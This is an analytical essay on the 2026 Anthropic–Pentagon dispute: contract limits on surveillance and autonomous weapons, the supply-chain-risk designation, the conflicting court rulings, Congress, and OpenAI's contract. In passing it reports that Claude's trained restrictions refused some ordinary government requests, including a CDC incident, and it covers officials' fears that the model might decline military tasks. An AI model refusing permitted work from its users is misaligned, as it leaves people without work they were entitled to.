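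The papers show that Anthropic was not trying to stay out of war, but they don't show that it had agreed to break its own rule, because a drone that flies itself does not necessarily decide whom to kill. The surveillance limit was also narrow. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that it did not protect foreigners.

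### Limits that Anthropic could not check

Anthropic had no reliable way to check whether the Pentagon was obeying the two limits. The district court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Once a partner had installed Claude on a military system, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

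Other accounts described Anthropic as having much more control over Claude on military systems, but the record does not support that description. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic also imposed the two limits through safeguards built into its models. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who led the negotiations, warned in a memo of possible "backdoors" and said that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The government's lawyers later backed away from the claim about backdoors and did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access.

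Training is a partial exception, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests will refuse them wherever it runs. In a related case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit said that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The government's lawyers in California repeatedly cited an incident involving users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who had the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

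Anthropic could shape a model before handing it over, but not afterwards. Training is also a poor way to enforce a ban on mass surveillance, because a model asked to summarise one person's records can't tell whether other copies are summarising the records of millions of others.

Anthropic could see little of how the military used Claude. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American airstrike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, according to The Intercept. The Wall Street Journal had reported in March that American commanders were using Claude in the bombing campaign, including to identify targets.

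The strike may not have broken Anthropic's terms even if Claude was involved, since the ban on autonomous warfare doesn't cover a target that a person has approved. But Anthropic would have struggled to find out whether it had. Microsoft could at least examine its own bills and emails to learn what Unit 8200 was doing, but Anthropic's models ran on other companies' platforms, so it would probably have needed a leak or an admission by the Pentagon.

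### The demand for all lawful uses

Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and started reading its contracts. He thought Anthropic's terms were too restrictive for military work, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the Pentagon's position changed abruptly in September. The two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI tools to military staff, and the Pentagon said the model must be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

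Pentagon negotiators then raised possible uses, such as missile defence and drone swarms, and Anthropic sometimes offered an exception. This exasperated Michael, who told an interviewer that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He also said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in operations. Both sides may be describing the same offer to waive the rules on request, which Anthropic may have seen as flexible and the military as a requirement to ask a supplier for permission.

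On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo that required "any lawful use" language in all AI contracts. One of its headings was "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". As Rosen points out, Hegseth also told the department in the memo to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memo made a compromise much harder, because Michael could no longer treat Anthropic's limits as one supplier's unusual terms. To accept them, he would have had to ask for an exception to his own department's policy.

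Six days later Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the proposed limits. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael's replies, in which he called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles".

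Much of the dispute was over a few phrases in the draft contract. On 15 February Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent might have been "lost in the back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*. He objected that American law permits some domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon's wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In a leaked memo summarised by Coinlive, he said that near the end of the negotiations the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a clause about acquiring and analysing data in bulk.

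The all-lawful-uses clause would have permitted much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent, including the bulk analysis of citizens' data, which worried it a great deal. An agency can often buy location records and browsing histories legally, but until recently it did not have enough analysts to read them all. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a long blog post on the dispute, describes how a model could search an entire database of messages and give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The post considers this lawful at present.

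Michael called the two limits "red herrings" in an interview with the technology publication Pirate Wires. AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves, he said, so it was "sort of nuts" to forbid the Pentagon to do the same. He had a point about consistency, but a government that misuses a profile built from such data can send soldiers or prosecutors after the person, which a company cannot do.

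### Two opposite threats

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies prioritise defence orders, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

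The first threat would have required Hegseth to find that Claude was too dangerous for military systems, and the second that the military could not do without it. Those findings conflict, so the threats make more sense as pressure on Anthropic not to refuse. Carrying out the second might also have let the government override a contract term that it had failed to negotiate away. Hegseth never used the act, so no court has decided whether it allows this.

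On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. He gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day "prove critical for our national defense" (quoted in PC Gamer). Better technology could therefore make the limit on autonomous weapons unnecessary. He objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with what AI could do with Americans' data, a problem that a more capable model would make worse.

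At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

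Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude that day. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that followed. Yet Michael was still negotiating. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording with the message "I think we are very close here". Later that day, Anthropic received the letter announcing its designation.

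### The Pentagon's case

Officials argued that the elected president and his appointees must decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. The institute's Joel Thayer put the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but said it could not expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

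They also argued that the armed forces cannot depend on a product whose maker may object to how they use it. In remarks quoted by The New American, Michael told an interviewer that he needed a "reliable, steady partner" who was "not going to wig out in the middle".

His main example came from an overseas operation in which Claude was used. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned that use in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier. The district court found no evidence showing what the executive was worried about or that Anthropic had tried to stop the use. Amodei had also told officials before the designation that the company had no objection to it. But the D.C. Circuit thought the episode had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

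The worry about dependence is reasonable even if Claude has no backdoor. Anthropic could have withheld the next version of Claude or trained it to refuse more requests, and the military would have needed months to replace it. A contractual ban can also slow a commander who wants to obey it. An officer with minutes to decide whether a missile defence system breaks a clause on autonomous weapons may not have time to call a lawyer or the supplier.

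Anthropic's refusal is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The refusal is a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz calls such restrictions "entirely ordinary procedure for defense contracts", though ordinary software terms rarely concern how a country fights.

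The argument about elected officials also has a gap. As Rosen explains, a Pentagon directive, not a statute, requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, so the department can change the requirement without asking Congress. She thinks contracts are no substitute for proper rules on military AI, which neither Congress nor the Pentagon had provided. Until somebody writes such rules, removing a supplier's limits leaves many of these decisions to the officials who want to use the technology.

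Some critics suspected Michael had a personal motive, because financial disclosures showed he held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. But the policy came from Hegseth's memo and applied to every supplier, so Michael's investments alone can't explain the demand.

### What made the refusal possible

The contract strengthened Anthropic's position because the limits were already in force. The Pentagon had to ask for a change, and the existing terms stood until Anthropic agreed or the contract ended. Amodei could also point out that officials had praised Claude and approved it for sensitive work under the same two limits, which made it hard to argue that the limits were unworkable.

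Nothing in the contract required Anthropic to refuse. Anthropic could waive the restrictions and had offered to waive most of them in the autumn. Its trustees had no authority over individual contracts. The company could have accepted the Pentagon's wording on 26 February without new leadership or new legal text, and said publicly that it trusted the law.

The refusal was therefore a choice by Anthropic's leaders. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei had also tied his reputation to the limits. In January he published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and on 12 February he gave The New York Times an interview on the subject. His staff, customers and the public would have noticed if he had given way two weeks later.

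It is harder to judge how much the staff influenced Amodei, because outsiders would not see a revolt that he avoided by refusing to drop the limits. He defended the decision in a message to employees on 27 February, saying Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity". He also had support in the wider industry, where thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief in the California case warning that the government's actions would chill debate about AI's dangers. Anthropic competes to hire researchers like these, so giving way might have harmed its recruiting.

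The company could also afford to lose this customer. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the annualised revenue of about $14 billion that Anthropic reported in February 2026. A small defence start-up with the same contract and convictions might have closed within months. Hegseth's threats were meant to make up for the Pentagon's weak position by putting Anthropic's other business at risk as well.

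### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon cancelled the $200 million agreement. A partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients.

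In public, Amodei was more reassuring, saying the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers because it applied only to Claude's use in Pentagon contracts. The D.C. Circuit quoted this in an April order declining to suspend one of the designations (reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court also saw some evidence that Anthropic had gained from refusing. Amodei had told employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store.

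The two estimates rest on different assumptions. The estimated loss of billions depended on the government enforcing Hegseth's wider boycott, which a California judge suspended on 26 March, less than a month after it was announced. Anthropic raised a record sum on the stock market in November. The refusal turned out to cost little for a company of its size, partly because a court intervened quickly. Another developer can't count on such a quick intervention, especially as the later rulings in Anthropic's two cases conflicted.

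None of the rulings required the Pentagon to keep Claude. In early March its chief information officer had given officials 180 days, or until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, but they missed that date. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, including all of Palantir's work on Maven (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

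Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that month that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Both men had an interest in describing the move as a success. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but attributed the difference mostly to features that GenAI.mil lacked.

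Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever supplied it. It now uses several, which will give the next supplier that wants to refuse less leverage. The military needed about seven months to remove Claude in 2026, but it could probably drop one of several interchangeable models much faster. Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do with AI, because rivals had agreed to supply their models for classified work.

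The government continued some dealings with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and briefed senior officials on it before letting outsiders use it. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

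According to the district court, talks about Mythos were still going on in late August while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its classified systems. Neither side has announced a deal to bring Claude back. But once Anthropic had a product officials could not easily get elsewhere, they were willing to work with a company they had called a threat to national security.

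## What the courts and Congress have done about supplier limits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In August a district judge in San Francisco ruled in one case that the government had illegally punished the company. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation at issue in the other case by two votes to one. The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, but neither ruled that the Pentagon must buy AI on a supplier's terms.

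### Two statutes with different wording

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 of Title 10 in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that run weapons or command troops. The secretary may do this only to address the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.

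Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law and is available to other agencies too. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. That wording is easier for the government to satisfy, because an American company that openly refuses a contract term is certainly a person, though hardly an adversary in the ordinary sense. A developer could also arguably "manipulate" a product just by building its own restrictions into it, whereas "subvert" suggests something hidden and hostile.

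Under either statute, the secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 also gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless the secretary finds an urgent national security need. Section 3252 has no such step but requires notice to committees of Congress. Hegseth used the urgency exception in section 4713. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received his written determination on 19 March, 16 days after it was dated.

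Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under Section 4713, so Anthropic could not bring all its claims before one judge.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None |
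| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon reacted to a refused contract term |
| Due process | The government should have heard Anthropic first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |

### Judge Lin's rulings in San Francisco

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her ruling, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, gave two examples of how far the measures went. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company with a customer service chatbot built on Claude could not have been a defence contractor, though neither restriction would do much to protect military systems.

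Five months later, in a final ruling on the claims, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

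Lin based the finding about motive largely on the government's own documents. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator. He wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The record showed no officials treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

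The government's lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. But they also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what its contract allowed. Accepting all lawful uses would not have removed that risk, and Lin took this as a concession that the refusal alone did not explain the punishment.

Courts apply a more lenient test to the government's reactions to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the test did not apply to the Pentagon's actions, because a customer can drop a supplier but doesn't normally order other companies to drop it too. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that test.

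On due process, Lin ruled that the government had to give Anthropic a hearing before it labelled the company a security threat and barred it from federal work. A hearing might have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company.

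She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. In her reading, Congress was worried about "covert acts or hacks", and a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one himself, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.

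The government's lawyers did not defend the broadest part of Hegseth's announcement, which barred military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, mostly because it had not developed the argument.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", Anthropic, against managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, which they were reluctant to do. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

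At the hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a Pentagon that distrusted Claude could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the Pentagon had needed to act fast and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

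The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined the two challenges.

In September, a D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, which Rao joined, cited the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had blocked some government requests, and the dispute over an overseas operation. Katsas also described how Anthropic trains the model on a "constitution" of principles, so that it weighs helpfulness against harm and respects values such as privacy. A model trained this way could sometimes decline a military order.

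The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, then let the company contest the decision. Lin had accepted that in a real emergency the government can act first and hold a hearing later, but she found no evidence of an emergency.

On free speech, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the passages that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes, he relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. Negotiations continued after Amodei published his essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only after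 Anthropic finally refused the all-lawful-uses clause.

Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide whether the action also violated the First Amendment.

### Which account of the motive is better

The different statutes explain part of the conflict. A court could reasonably decide that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under one law but was a "person" who might "manipulate" a product under the other. Lin was also ruling on a government-wide ban and a commercial boycott, which are much harder to explain as purchasing decisions than an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

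But the two courts also read the same events in opposite ways. The timeline supports Katsas's reading less than he suggests, because Anthropic's final refusal and its most prominent public criticism were the same statement, which Amodei published on 26 February. Anger about either the refusal or the criticism could explain the punishment the next day. His stronger evidence is that the Pentagon had put up with years of advocacy, including the January essay.

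Lin's account better explains Michael's memo, which complained about the press as well as the contract, and the email he sent the day after Hegseth signed the designation, which said a deal was "very close." It is hard to see why the Pentagon would be close to a deal with a company it believed might sabotage its weapons. The email fits better with a fear that Claude might refuse some tasks, since new terms could have partly addressed that. So the Pentagon may have had a real concern about reliability and also wanted to make an example of Anthropic. In that case, the outcome depends on whether the Pentagon would have used the designation without the public dispute, given that it could have just ended the contract instead.

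*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling on the statute. Frazier argues that Congress's own words describe different threats from the one the Pentagon found in Anthropic. Lin made a similar point about the older law, whose drafters wrote about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Anthropic's difficulty is that Congress chose broader words in 2018, and some judges won't use a committee's explanation to narrow them.

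The majority's reading could reach many other suppliers. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict what a large language model will do. Lin noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

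The D.C. Circuit also treated trained refusals as evidence of risk, although they are among the few limits that still work on a classified network. A developer that uses its safety stack to protect its red lines may therefore be giving the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude it.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A rehearing would normally cancel the September judgment. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* He thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample.

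In San Francisco, Lin refused to delay her permanent injunction by even seven days. On 2 April, the government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If that court agreed with Lin about the motive while the D.C. Circuit's decision stood, two appeals courts would have drawn opposite conclusions from the same record, and the Supreme Court would be more likely to step in.

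For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts and subcontracts. Lin's ruling protects the company's other business, so civilian agencies can buy Claude, and defence contractors can use it for commercial customers without losing their military contracts.

### The government can still choose another supplier

Even Lin's ruling would not have saved Anthropic's contract. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her August ruling also left agencies free to end their contracts lawfully.

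The law therefore gives a developer that insists on limits some protection from punishment, but not from losing the government as a customer. The developer has a legal claim if officials try to ruin its unrelated business or label it a saboteur without good evidence. It has almost no claim if they only decline to renew its contract, or if they require every bidder to accept an all-lawful-uses clause from the start.

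Even that protection depends heavily on evidence. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media and attributed it to Anthropic's ideology. More careful officials could have steered work away from the company's partners without giving a reason, and a supplier that suspected this would struggle to prove it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's boycott by quietly declining to sign contracts with companies that ignored it.

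A company that refuses in public may also have a stronger free speech claim than one that refuses in private. Lin treated Anthropic's private explanations as protected speech too, but much of her evidence of retaliation concerned the public dispute. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the First Amendment doesn't protect a refusal to sign, even if the company has strong moral reasons for it. A company that refused privately would have to rely mainly on due process and the limits of the designation statutes, and the two courts disagree on both.

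A small developer would also need enough money to survive a slow case. The Washington case had run for more than six months before Anthropic lost at the first stage.

### What Congress has done

Congress does not appear to have made either of Anthropic's limits a general statutory ban on the Pentagon. Most of its laws on autonomous weapons require the military to report what it is doing. The annual defence act passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The following year's act added regular reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, and declared that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

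Congress has come closer to acting on surveillance. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The bill would have cut off much of the purchased data that Anthropic did not want Claude to analyse, although it was not mainly about AI.

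In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to drop, but they would apply whichever company supplied the model.

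A bill from a senator in the minority party seldom gets its own vote, so supporters of such limits usually try to attach them to the annual defence authorisation act. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and a president can block a single clause only by vetoing the whole bill. Trump vetoed the act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. In recent years Congress has usually finished the defence act in December, so the new majority's first full chance to write one will probably come later in 2027. Its committee chairs will decide which amendments get a hearing. To pass a ban over Trump's veto, Democrats would still need two-thirds of each house, including many Republican votes.

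The committees could investigate much sooner. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for one. A new chair could demand the explanation in January, along with records of how the military uses the models it now buys from Anthropic's competitors. Congress could also resolve the disagreement between the two courts by amending both statutes so that a dispute over contract terms does not, by itself, count as a supply-chain risk.

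### The case for putting limits in law

People who want stricter limits have good reason to prefer a statute to a company's refusal. A statute would bind the Pentagon itself, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by changing suppliers, as it did when Anthropic refused. The limit would also apply under an all-lawful-uses clause, because a use that Congress prohibits is no longer lawful. A later Congress would have to vote to remove it.

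Opponents of supplier limits can reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security, but objects to letting a supplier veto lawful military uses. A rule made by Congress would answer that objection, because voters can remove the people who wrote it and commanders would have to learn one set of limits instead of a different set for each supplier.

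Anthropic accepts much of this. In the statement announcing his refusal, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. His complaint that surveillance law is out of date supports a new law at least as much as a contract term.

Thayer's position is weak on timing, because Congress has not yet decided what bulk analysis of purchased data the law should allow. A company's refusal is a poor substitute for legislation, but Anthropic could refuse in two days, while Congress has debated the purchase of personal data for years.

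A statute would need someone to enforce it too. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their messages. People whose records a model had searched in secret would face the same obstacle. Congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general can demand classified records, which Anthropic never could. A ban would be much easier to enforce if it required the military to log its AI searches and gave those officials access to the logs, rather than relying on the targets to sue.

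## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, clause by clause

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day it published several of the agreement's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three red lines: OpenAI's technology would not be used to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely matched the limits the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for keeping.

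Most of the contract is secret, so the clauses OpenAI chose to publish are most of what outsiders can examine. The Intercept (2026) asked for specific wording in March and got links to Altman's earlier statements. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction" that now runs until June 2027. The deal for classified networks appears to amend that award. The journalist Jack Poulson has pointed out that other transactions do not have to appear on the government's public spending website.

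### "All lawful purposes"

The first clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

These conditions add little. A lawful use is already consistent with the law, and the military sets its own operational requirements. The protocols might matter if someone outside the Pentagon wrote them. But an analysis for the AI company Answer.AI, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), says no established protocols of this kind exist yet and the military could probably write its own.

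OpenAI accepted the wording that Hegseth's January memo required and that Anthropic refused, so any real limit had to come from the later clauses or from the technology.

### The weapons clause

The published contract bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". OpenAI's red line has no such condition. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause lets a model direct it.

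It is doubtful that any rule often requires human control. The main Pentagon policy is Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's contract cites in its January 2023 version. According to the Department of War, it requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that operators do not have to be in constant control, and that American diplomats in 2016 called the phrase deliberately vague. Michael Horowitz, whose office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

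A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that a commander exercises enough judgement by deciding to launch a drone swarm, and that nothing "requires human control" after that. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the clause must prohibit something, since courts try to avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. But a company with a firm red line shouldn't have to rely on that argument.

The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that already need a human's approval "under the same authorities". If no law or policy requires a person to approve a loyalty score, the clause does not stop a model from assigning one.

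The last sentence on weapons is more specific. It cites the 2023 directive by date and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to go through rigorous testing in realistic conditions, but a weapon that passes every test can still choose its own targets.

### If the Pentagon rewrites its directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. Public reporting does not make clear whether he met the 3 September deadline. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says some Democrats in Congress feared that the administration wanted to weaken safety rules and human involvement. Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the order for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz thought an update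 made sense because the technology had changed so much, but said that everything depended on what the update contained.

The Pentagon plans to use more autonomous weapons. Hegseth has proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent reported in December that officials were working to near-term deadlines to set it up (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

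Suppose the new directive lets drone swarms choose and attack targets inside a marked area with no further human decision, and lets commanders skip some of the testing in wartime. OpenAI's models could help direct such a swarm only if the contract follows the new policy.

OpenAI says in its published answers that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep meeting those standards even if the laws or policies later change. Asked online what "applicable law" meant, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed". On this reading, the swarm would have to comply with the 2023 directive for as long as the contract lasted.

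Howard and Versweyveld think the published words do not achieve this. They argue that "lawful" ordinarily refers to the law in force when someone acts, and that the sentence citing the directive describes the Pentagon's current rules without committing it to keep them in place. They also rely on two Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim, and in 1906 Congress banned free passes. The court ruled in 1911 that the railroad no longer had to honour them. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts requiring them to follow all applicable statutes and regulations. According to Howard and Versweyveld, the court took this to include laws passed later.

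Lawyers use a "freezing clause" to tie a contract to the law as it stood on a certain date. These clauses are found mostly in international investment agreements. Howard and Versweyveld argue that nobody would need them if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. They also doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government.

They are probably right about "all lawful purposes", but their cases are weaker evidence about the directive. The 1906 law forbade the railroad to keep its promise, whereas the Pentagon could comply with a looser weapons directive and still keep its promise to follow the stricter one. Agencies can agree to do more than the law requires, as the Pentagon did when it accepted Anthropic's original limits. *Winstar* also helps OpenAI in one respect, because the court held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks even though Congress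 had changed the law.

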